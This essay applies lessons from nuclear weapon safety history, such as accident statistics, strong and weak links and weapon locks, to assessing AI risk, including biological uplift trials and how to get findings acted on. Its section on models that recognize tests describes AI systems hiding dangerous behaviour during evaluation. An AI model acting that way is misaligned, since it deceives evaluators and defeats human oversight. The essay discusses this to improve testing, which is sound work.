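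Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer whose conversations with Scouras led to the study, compares risks by multiplying likelihood by harm. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he reasoned that a full-scale nuclear war could kill 10,000 times as many people as a terrorist's bomb, so terrorism would be the greater risk only if it were more than 10,000 times as likely. This is a reasonable way to decide which problem deserves more attention overall, but it doesn't help an official choose between inspecting ports and changing launch procedures. A report on AI should therefore give the likelihood and the harm separately.

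The APL study covers four ways to estimate likelihood. One is to study historical cases, including near misses. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists 12 episodes in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized use. His definition of contemplating use includes ordering a study of nuclear options during a crisis, but not routine planning in peacetime. He also looks for similar crises in which leaders never seriously considered nuclear weapons, because comparing the two groups can show what makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

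Cases show how a disaster could start, but not how likely it is. Nobody knows exactly how close each near miss came, and Bennett's count of near misses is a minimum because governments have strong reasons to hide them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Americans learned of this only in 2002.

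AI may already have had near misses. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. To learn much from that figure, a center would need a definition as clear as Bennett's and some idea of how many cases the company missed.

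A second method is elicitation, which means asking experts for estimates in a structured way. It can fill gaps where no data exist, but experts may disagree widely even about events they took part in. Hellman collected several judgments of the risk during the Cuban missile crisis. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, while Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, recalled no real risk. According to his speechwriter, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. He may have meant any war with the Soviet Union, which is a good reason to define the event before asking for estimates. Averaging these answers would hide the disagreement.

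Scouras warns that people are also bad at judging their own uncertainty, for instance when they give a range they are 90% sure of. He still wants experts to give a range, because readers otherwise tend to assume the uncertainty is negligible. Narrow questions probably work best. For example, a power company's engineer can say more about how long it takes to fix a software flaw than about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

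Probabilistic risk assessment splits a disaster into a chain of steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines those probabilities. In an APL chapter on this method, Hellman argues that an estimate can be useful even if it is accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100. If nuclear deterrence had a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each year, the risk would be acceptable. If the chance were 1% a year, a child born today who lives for 85 years would have a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war (1 − 0.99<sup>85</sup>).

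Hellman's own estimate is about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He rules out 10% because the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would then be 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or less than 1 in 500. That argument is sound. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war, but this is mostly intuition. At 0.1% a year, the chance of 60 years without a nuclear war would be 94%, so the historical record is no evidence against that figure. Hellman says most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with him, but that shows only that the intuition is common. His policy conclusion is more robust than his estimate, since even 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century.

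The fourth method, complex-systems analysis, examines how the parts of a system affect one another, including in unplanned ways. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the crisis, the Air Force had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, so a navigation error left individual pilots able to start a nuclear war. An analyst mapping out chains of events beforehand would probably have missed this one. Complex-systems analysis rarely produces a probability, but it can show where a risk assessment is incomplete.

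### What a clean record proves

Suppose a center runs a test *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

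By this rule, 300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If users gave a model a million similar tasks a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

If the risk of nuclear war was the same every year, sixty years without one put the upper bound on that risk at about 5% a year. This rules out Hellman's figure of 10% but is consistent with both 3% and 0.001%.

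AI analysts have an advantage over nuclear strategists because they can run a model millions of times. But the trials have to be independent and resemble the situation the analysts are worried about. If a center tests 3 million rewordings of the same 100 prompts and the event never occurs, it may learn little more than it would from 100 trials, which give an upper bound of 3% on the event's probability.

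### Barriers that fail together

Most safety arguments combine several barriers. An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, and have staff review suspicious accounts. If each barrier fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A single event could defeat all three barriers. A thief who copies the model's weights avoids the classifier and the staff, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. If the probability of such a theft is 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 101 in a million, and theft accounts for 100 of that. Halving the chance of theft would therefore cut the total almost in half, while making every barrier ten times as reliable would barely change it.

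In January 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Short circuits or human error had left such switches in the wrong position on earlier flights. Anyone who had given each mechanism a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and multiplied those chances together, would have put the chance of losing those three at one in a million.

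### The 1968 limits on accidental detonation

In the late 1960s, US agencies were still calculating the safety of nuclear weapons in incompatible ways. Some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident in their figures. It was often unclear whether a probability applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a weapon's lifetime.

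In a letter dated March 14, 1968, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces them. In normal storage and operation, the probability that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire, it may not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming.

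An official reading these numbers would still need to know that the limits apply to each weapon separately and cover only malfunctioning components. For a stockpile of 30,000 weapons, one in a billion per weapon comes to about 1 in 33,000 for the whole stockpile. A weapon could also meet both limits and still explode because a commander mistook a false alarm for an attack.

The accident record couldn't prove that a design met the limits. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of detonation per accident is below about 9%. Even that bound is too low, because in many early accidents the nuclear core was not inside the weapon. Testing enough parts to show a one-in-a-million failure rate wasn't practical either. Wolfgang says it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts,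 more than anyone would ever build, and by the rule of three it would take 3 million.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore based their safety argument on the weapon's design. They put the parts needed for detonation behind barriers that keep out stray electricity. Switches called strong links let power through only after receiving a complicated signal that is very unlikely to occur by accident. If safety systems fail independently, each 1 time in 1,000, then two will both fail one time in a million, and three will all fail one time in a billion. Engineers need only about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

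A fire could still ruin every strong link, so the engineers added a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails well before the strong links do. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar in a fire and the strong link to a steel lock. Engineers can heat the parts to check which fails first, without waiting for a million accidents. The weak link is the most convincing part of the argument because it addresses a cause that could make all the strong links fail together, instead of assuming there isn't one.

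The argument depends on knowing how materials behave. When Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components, they found that some of their basic assumptions were wrong. For example, wires on opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. Weaver also cautions that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a design gets more complex. Refitting the older weapons took decades, even though RAND had analyzed the danger of accidental detonation in a 1958 memorandum.

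AI developers could use weak links too. A computer running a dangerous model could require a fresh key from a separate machine every few minutes, so the model stops if the connection fails. This wouldn't stop a stolen copy from running on someone else's computer, so that risk would need its own analysis.

### RAND's red-team study of biological attacks

A risk assessment of biological misuse has to estimate how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers call this "uplift", though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as its main term because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

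RAND ran an early controlled experiment on this question with AI models available in summer 2023. In the experiment, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 main teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans on a 9-point scale.

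Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues say it could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times the sample. That multiple looks too low, because precision usually improves with the square root of the sample size, so it would take closer to 20 times as many teams. The published statistics imply a 95% range for the effect of a model from about −1.2 points (hurting) to +0.8 points (helping).

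The researchers nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. Their other evidence included chat logs in which no model supplied critical information. But one of the two models often refused to answer, so its results reflect its safeguards as well as its knowledge. RAND added that the study could not disprove the risk.

Differences between people mattered more than access to a model. RAND added a team of specialists in getting around safeguards, and that team's plan got the highest score, 5.24. Judging by the logs, the team owed this mainly to reading scientific papers. The experts also did not formally discuss this plan, and such discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same reduction, the plan would have scored below the best main team's 5.11.

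The report also gives a historical base rate of 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. It converts this to 0.0001%, but the correct figure is about 0.017%. Such attacks have been rare, which is reassuring, but the past rate can't show what would happen if the necessary skills became much easier to acquire.

### What later studies found

RAND later published a much more worried assessment by other researchers. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments had created a false sense of security. In their view, evaluators used inadequate benchmarks and put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't easily put into words. They put questions to three models from 2024 and judged that they could accurately guide a motivated user through work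 relevant to making dangerous viruses.

Brent and McKelvey tested what models can explain. They had no control group and didn't ask novices to carry out the instructions, so their evidence doesn't show what users can do with the explanations. Their conclusion is compatible with the 2024 result because the models were newer and the test was different. Publishing both papers suggests that a center isn't suppressing disagreement among its staff.

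In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a series of safe tasks that model the making of a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use leading AI models without the companies' safety classifiers, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

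With so few successes, the ratio between the two rates could be from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether they helped a little or not at all.

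Newer models would probably help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had made the right choices before one hands-on task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked practical skill. But notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41% instead of 21%.

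Some of the bad advice came from the models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that a lack of tacit knowledge will keep novices from succeeding.

The effect looks much larger on computer tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested 10 people without a technical background on written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 people with a technical background on coding tasks. AI agents could also reduce the expertise an attacker needs. RAND's Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents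 Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that agents could start using specialized biology software.

Amazon researchers and outside specialists ran a larger planning study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They defined in advance who counted as a non-expert and what would count as a material effect. They also distinguished help with writing a plan from help with improving an existing one. Only the radiological plans showed a confirmed material effect, although the model sometimes gave expert-level instructions for the other weapon types.

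Research centers should copy the practice of setting the threshold first. It makes it harder for anyone, including a sponsor, to decide after seeing the results that a large effect doesn't matter. Amazon was testing its own product, so someone with less at stake also needs to confirm its finding.

### Models that recognize a test

Frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested from clues such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave or a fictional company's files that look too tidy. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would pass but could still be dangerous in use.

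A model's ability to recognize tests undermines the rule of three, which assumes that a test is like any other use of the model. Suppose a center runs 300 tests for loss of control and observes none, but the model recognized 270 of them as tests. If the model's behavior in those 270 tells the center nothing about how it acts elsewhere, only 30 useful trials remain, and the upper bound on the rate of loss of control rises from 1% to 10%. The center can't fix this just by discarding the tests in which the model mentions its suspicion, because the model may recognize other tests without writing anything down.

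Different tests can also fail together if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a center uses three tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, all three miss it 1 time in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognizes all three and hides its dangerous behavior, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, which is at least 50 times as high. A fourth test of the same kind would hardly lower that chance.

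Adding a method that depends less on how the model behaves, such as examining its internal activity, would be more useful. Testers can also observe the model after release and build scenarios from records of real work, because such scenarios are harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In studies of misuse, they should train the model to do its best on the task to check whether it is holding back. A long trial with human users may be less prone to this problem because their questions are more like ordinary ones, but the problem can still occur.

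### What to tell the official

A research center should give officials its estimate of an unprecedented risk as a range, along with the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would change it. In a hypothetical case, an official has to decide whether to restrict a new AI model because of the risk of biological weapons. The range for the model's effect comes from the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues, but the other numbers are invented. A real study would need a new trial with that model.

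| Input | Low | High | Who could narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 10 | Intelligence agencies |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Biologists and weapons specialists |
| Factor by which the model multiplies that chance | 0.74 | 2.62 | Randomized trials |

Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks per year is between 0.0001 and 0.1. None of this thousandfold range comes from uncertainty about AI. Another trial could show whether the model helps, but it couldn't make the overall estimate precise. The center might do better to ask the intelligence agencies about the number of attempts, or to study why past attempts failed.

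A break-even point, like the one in the bomber example, may be enough. Suppose the official would restrict the model if it added more than one expected attack per 1,000 years. If the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, it exceeds that limit only when the risk without it is above about one attack per 400 years. If it multiplies the chance by 2.6, it exceeds the limit when the risk without it is above about one attack per 1,600 years. The official can then ask specialists whether the existing risk is above or below those figures.

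The report should also list the assumptions that would change the estimate most if they were wrong. In this case, these include the assumptions that attackers can't get the model's weights, that the safeguards hold, that the attackers resemble the people in the trial, and that the model showed its full capabilities during tests. The center should state how much the estimate would change if each assumption failed, because a list of caveats without numbers gives the official little to act on.

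Finally, the center should date the estimate, state the model version, and list events that would require revisiting the estimate, such as a new jailbreak or a trial showing a much larger effect. An official who relied on RAND's 2024 study in December 2026 would be using evidence about models more than three years old. If the range includes values on both sides of the official's threshold, the center should say so and name the measurement most likely to resolve the uncertainty, even if the official would prefer a single number.

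## Get a finding acted on: missiles, weapon locks and nuclear safety

Officials don't always act on sound analysis. In 1954 the Air Force ordered intercontinental missiles to be built about four months after receiving advice about them. Twenty years later, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories warned that older nuclear weapons might not be safe in a fire or crash, yet one type stayed on alert aircraft until 1990. The engineers had good evidence and a fix, so the quality of their analysis doesn't explain why the response was so much slower.

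| Case | Finding | Who carried it | Who decided | Delay | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | Lighter hydrogen warheads made it practical | RAND and a committee under John von Neumann | Air Force leaders | About 4 months | Soviet hydrogen bomb; an Air Force official who wanted faster progress |
| Locks on weapons | A lock could prevent unauthorized use | RAND, then the weapons laboratories and a congressional committee | President Kennedy | 3 years 8 months | More weapons at allied bases; a new administration |
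| Older weapons | A fire or crash could defeat the safety devices | Sandia, then a consultant, a senator and the press | Defense Secretary Cheney | About 16 years | The end of the Cold War |
| RAND's methods | Compare forces by purpose, cost and effect | Former RAND staff | Defense Secretary McNamara | Years before 1961, then months | McNamara already liked quantitative management |

### The intercontinental missile

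In the early 1950s the Air Force was developing Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), at low priority. Atomic warheads were heavy, so the missile would have been enormous. It also had to land within about 1,500 feet of its target, and nobody knew how to guide a missile that accurately over 5,000 miles.

Hydrogen bombs eased both problems. Engineers expected to make these bombs light enough for a smaller missile, and the bombs were typically hundreds of times as powerful as atomic bombs. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so a warhead 500 times as powerful does the same damage about eight times as far away. A missile carrying one could miss by two miles and still destroy a city.

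Bruno Augenstein at RAND and a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann both reported in February 1954 that an ICBM was now practical. According to the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program*, they thought the United States could field one in time to counter the Soviet threat if the program got exceptional people, enough money and a new style of management. The Air Force had a development plan by May. In June its vice chief of staff, General Thomas White, ordered work to proceed at the highest possible speed. By early August, Brigadier General Bernard Schriever had set up a small staff near Los Angeles to run the program.

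Trevor Gardner acted on the advice quickly because he had asked for it and wanted to use it. He handled research and development for the secretary of the Air Force and had set up von Neumann's committee to find out why missile work was so slow, according to a U.S. Space Force history. He produced his own plan on March 11, a month after the committee reported (dates from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*).

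RAND probably wasn't essential to this decision, since a committee of eminent scientists reached the same conclusion in the same month. Many historians blamed the Air Force's earlier inaction on its attachment to bombers, but Gainor (2011) argues in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* that early atomic weapons were too weak, and long-range missiles too difficult, to justify a high priority before 1954. If that's right, an equally good RAND report in 1950 would have changed little. The Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953 added urgency, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*, an Air Force account from 1958, says "we were energized by technology and not by intelligence data."

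Even after White's order, a White House science panel under James Killian was still asking the National Security Council in February 1955 to give the missile the highest national priority. The Air Force Historical Foundation reproduces the recommendation. In the fall of 1955, 42 separate authorities could review parts of the program, until new procedures cut the number to ten. Atlas first flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959.

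### Locks on nuclear weapons

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, completed *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. The memorandum proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and making wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing until they detect the conditions of a real, authorized attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

Sandia's engineers came to the lock through a different problem, the safety of demolition charges. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that they couldn't protect these charges with sensors, because a soldier places a charge and leaves, so there is no distinctive motion to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses. In 1960 his colleagues Leon Smith and Don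 Cotter described it in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. They were discussing safety and weren't thinking about controlling who could fire a weapon.

That December, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe with Agnew as its scientific adviser. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the weapons it assigned to allied forces, and the members doubted that it did. Agnew later recalled seeing armed aircraft guarded by a single young American with a rifle. He realized that Sandia's switch could keep an ally, or anyone else, from using a weapon until the United States sent the code.

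The idea still had opponents. Three high-level groups studied it in 1961 and early 1962, and some of the studies recommended no new hardware because guards and procedures seemed sufficient. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Meanwhile, Cotter and Smith took a working lock, with its control box and batteries, to one Washington briefing after another. It weighed about 25 pounds, and they carried it as hand luggage.

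On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all US nuclear weapons supporting NATO, and the weapons program got an extra $23 million to supply them. The order was narrower than Iklé's proposal because it left out most of the bombers and missiles under the Strategic Air Command.

RAND deserves some of the credit, but probably less than half. The clearest link is the Livermore laboratory's research program on weapon control, which started around 1958, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work. The later manuals and policies also resemble what he proposed. But by Stevens's account, the prototype came out of Sandia's safety work, and the congressional trip connected it with a problem that politicians cared about. Stevens worked at Sandia and may favor its role. Still, he makes a fair point that many think tanks of the period had concepts and many companies could build to a specification,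 but few organizations did both.

Even if Iklé's readers had fully agreed with him in 1958, no lock was available for them to order. An analyst who can't build the remedy should therefore look early for someone who can.

### Sandia's warning of 1974

Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission on November 15, 1974, about the laboratory's concerns over older weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Fowler explained that engineers had designed most bombs and missiles carried by aircraft for long storage and short trips. In the early 1960s the military began keeping many of them loaded on aircraft, ready to go, where a fire or crash was much more likely.

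Sandia had examined all these weapons and found that none was predictably safe in such an accident. Heat could create an electrical path around a safety switch by charring plastic or melting solder, and stray current could operate the switch itself. Fowler attached a record of faults since 1961 in which switches had moved when they shouldn't have.

Sandia had already developed the strong links and weak links that would make a weapon fail safely. Fowler also proposed to retire seven weapon types or refit them with this system, and to replace four others, over about ten years. One of the seven was the W69, the warhead on the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM) that B-52 bombers carried. The W69 had entered the stockpile in February 1972, four years after the Pentagon set its numerical limits on accidental detonation.

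Until the work was done, Stevens writes, Sandia wanted the government to take two steps that needed no new hardware: tell the defense secretary about the risk, and keep these weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded mostly by asking for studies. Sandia displayed scorched and crushed weapon parts to support its case, and by 1990 it had briefed about 5,000 people. Some improvements followed, but the SRAM stayed on alert. The 1985 report that reprints the letter describes one improvement, a rebuilt bomb with modern safety parts.

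In 1988 Robert Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer who had pressed the issue since 1973, invited the government's top nuclear weapons council to a briefing on the older weapons but got no reply. Sandia's president then raised the matter with the under secretary of energy, who agreed it was serious and said both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it. That led to another round of letters between lower-level officials.

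The first real progress came by chance in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy, Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and promised to raise it with him. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had already led a review of weapon safety, was then hired to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

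In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned, and in May the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the SRAM on alert. Cheney took the missile off alert temporarily in June. A joint study by the two departments agreed in July that the missile wasn't safe enough, and on December 9 Cheney made its removal from alert permanent.

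Congress had meanwhile appointed a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the whole stockpile. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), came out days after Cheney's final decision, so it can't have caused the withdrawal, although the panel's appointment may have added pressure. The panel found that officials had failed to address serious issues for at least a decade, and saw no technical reason to further delay fitting modern safety systems.

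### Why it took sixteen years

Sandia's own managers were the first obstacle. When Fowler and Peurifoy presented the plan internally in February 1974, two other vice presidents objected that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research. The leadership sided with them. Fowler went to Washington without the laboratory's full support, which made him easier to ignore.

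Officials in Washington also had reasons to take the warning personally. Cotter, who had carried the prototype lock to briefings in the early 1960s, was by 1974 the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy. Stevens says the burned parts made Cotter furious. As an engineer, Cotter had persuaded a reluctant military to accept new safety devices, but now he managed the stockpile being criticized.

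Responsibility was also divided. The energy agency designed the weapons, and the Defense Department decided where to put them. The energy agency couldn't take a missile off an airplane, and the Defense Department could always say it needed more technical advice. A safety committee created in 1989 didn't solve this because, by Stevens's count, the Defense Department's side had six votes to the Energy Department's two.

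The National Security Archive (2022), in its introduction to Stevens's history, describes a contrasting case involving the Polaris submarine missile. A safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with the metal shields around some circuits. Richard Shay, an Atomic Energy Commission official, considered the Navy's proposed changes inadequate. Carl Walske, then the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, agreed with him. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise. The cases differ in other ways, but in this one a person with authority over the Navy's choice accepted the finding.

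Waiting to remove the SRAM always looked reasonable. A replacement was on the way, and the House Armed Services Committee's panel concluded that old weapons had stayed in service partly because officials expected new ones. The country had also had no damaging nuclear weapon accident since it stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968. Removing the missile also had a real military drawback, since bomber crews would have used it to attack air defenses on the way to their targets. That drawback looked much smaller in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, so I can't credit the evidence alone for officials finally accepting it.

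Sandia also softened its message. In early 1989 its president signed a last, toned-down letter about the missile and sent it to an acting assistant secretary instead of the under secretary, hoping to preserve good relations. Nobody answered. That March, Sandia's lawyers reviewed whether the laboratory had told the government enough and concluded that it had met its obligations. They were probably right, but requiring a laboratory to report a problem accomplishes little if nobody has to respond.

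Stevens took part in these disputes and is hard on the officials who resisted, so his account of their motives calls for some caution. The 1990 joint study is better evidence that Sandia was right. It supported Sandia even though a Pentagon official had insisted that it estimate probabilities, over the Energy Department's objection that damaged weapons behave too unpredictably for that.

### RAND's analysts in the Pentagon

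In 1961 RAND researchers brought their ideas into the Defense Department by taking jobs there. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, his comptroller. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, ran systems analysis under Hitch, and Henry Rowen of the bomber bases team took a post in international security.

Hitch introduced program budgeting, which RAND staff had been advocating since the early 1950s. Until then each service had drawn up its own budget, mostly a year at a time, under headings such as pay and construction. Hitch grouped forces by purpose and projected their costs five years ahead. The Navy's missile submarines now appeared beside the Air Force's bombers and missiles, so McNamara could ask which provided the most surviving warheads for the money. Hitch suggested trying the system on a few programs first, but McNamara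 wanted the whole department to adopt it within a year, and it did. The Pentagon was still using a modified version six decades later.

McNamara embraced another RAND idea only briefly. In early 1961, RAND strategist William Kaufmann briefed him on a plan to target Soviet forces initially and spare Soviet cities, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy the cities later. The Soviet Union would then have a reason to spare American cities. McNamara adopted the doctrine publicly in June 1962 but soon began to back away from it. The Air Force was using it to justify more bombers and missiles, Soviet leaders could read it as preparation for a first strike, and several allies disliked it. By 1964 McNamara was emphasizing the ability to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, though war plans kept some options for avoiding cities.

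McNamara quickly adopted both program budgeting and the no-cities doctrine because he trusted the analysts who proposed them. Program budgeting lasted because it helped him prepare the defense budget each year. His trust didn't make the no-cities doctrine any sounder, because it depended on Soviet leaders fighting a nuclear war with restraint, which no analyst could test.

Many officers resented the newcomers. Thomas White, the general who had ordered the ICBM program to full speed, complained in 1963 about "tree-full-of-owls" intellectuals who lacked experience of war. Later critics blamed McNamara's reliance on numbers for misleading measures of progress in Vietnam, although Enthoven's office had little say in how the war was fought. Former RAND staff were now overruling the Air Force, which was still RAND's main sponsor and came to suspect RAND's loyalty.

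A center could lend staff to an agency for a year or two. The Drell panel wanted Congress to make this easier for weapons specialists, who could hold only advisory posts if they planned to return to their old employers. But the restriction has a purpose, because an official who expects to return to a center shouldn't decide whether to renew its contract or whether its findings are correct.

### What made officials act

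A remedy was available in all four cases, but the SRAM case shows that having one isn't enough to get a finding acted on. A remedy helps most when the official can order it without waiting for anyone else. Cheney eventually took the SRAM off alert, the cheapest measure Sandia had proposed in 1974.

Analysts differ on how hard to push a remedy. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, ends his 2008 RAND memoir with a set of maxims, including "go to the top" and avoid "recommendations". A center can follow both by showing a senior official that a measure would work, and what it would cost, while leaving the choice to the official.

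It matters even more that one person has the authority to make the decision. Gardner and White could start the missile program, and Kennedy could settle the argument over locks, but Sandia spent years writing to people who could only pass its letters on.

Congress was important in both weapon safety and control cases. Its members did little of the analysis, but they could question a cabinet secretary in a way a laboratory engineer couldn't. Both times the contact was partly luck, because Agnew happened to know about a switch when he joined the trip and Glenn happened to be in New Mexico. The Drell panel tried to make such access routine by proposing permanent red teams that could take unresolved safety disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy.

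The Soviet bomb test, the tour of European bases and the Washington Post's story each gave officials a reason to act when they did. A center can have its work ready for events like these, but it can't schedule them, and it shouldn't leak classified findings to create one.

These lessons come from findings that officials eventually accepted. Officials may never have acted on other warnings that were just as sound and also had a remedy, someone responsible for it and a supporter in Congress.

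### Nine days before release

Suppose a center is testing a new AI model for CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Nine days before the planned public release, the center finds that the model has passed the classified threshold for cyber capability. Even the missile decision of 1954, the quickest of those prompted by an outside report, took about four months. The center therefore has to arrange nearly everything needed to get a finding acted on before the test begins.

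The center should first establish who makes each decision. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director probably determines whether the model is covered, but the developer still chooses when to release it, and the Commerce Department can intervene with export controls. If the center reports only to CISA, it may repeat Sandia's experience. Its agreement should name one official at each agency and one executive at the developer, with a deputy for each, and the center should send them all the finding on the same day.

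The center should also prepare remedies in advance, such as a two-week delay, a release limited to trusted partners, or stronger safeguards on the most dangerous functions. For each one, officials need to know how much danger would remain and how soon the developer could put it in place.

They won't have time to become certain. In an invented example, a two-week delay costs the developer $100 million. If the model is over the threshold, the delay gives partners time to fix flaws that would otherwise cause $500 million in damage. The delay is worth its cost if the finding has more than a 20% chance (100/500) of being correct, so a center that is 60% sure could reasonably support it. But the developer may disagree, because it pays for the delay while other people get most of the benefit.

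| Days left | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 | The center calls the named officials and the developer, and gives them the score and its margin of error |
| 8 to 7 | A second team repeats the most important tests, while the developer looks for mistakes |
| 6 | The center sends a two-page memo with the result, the remedies and their costs |
| 5 to 4 | The officials and the developer meet |
| 3 | The responsible official decides in writing, even if the decision is to do nothing |
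| 2 | If there is no decision, the center uses its second channel |

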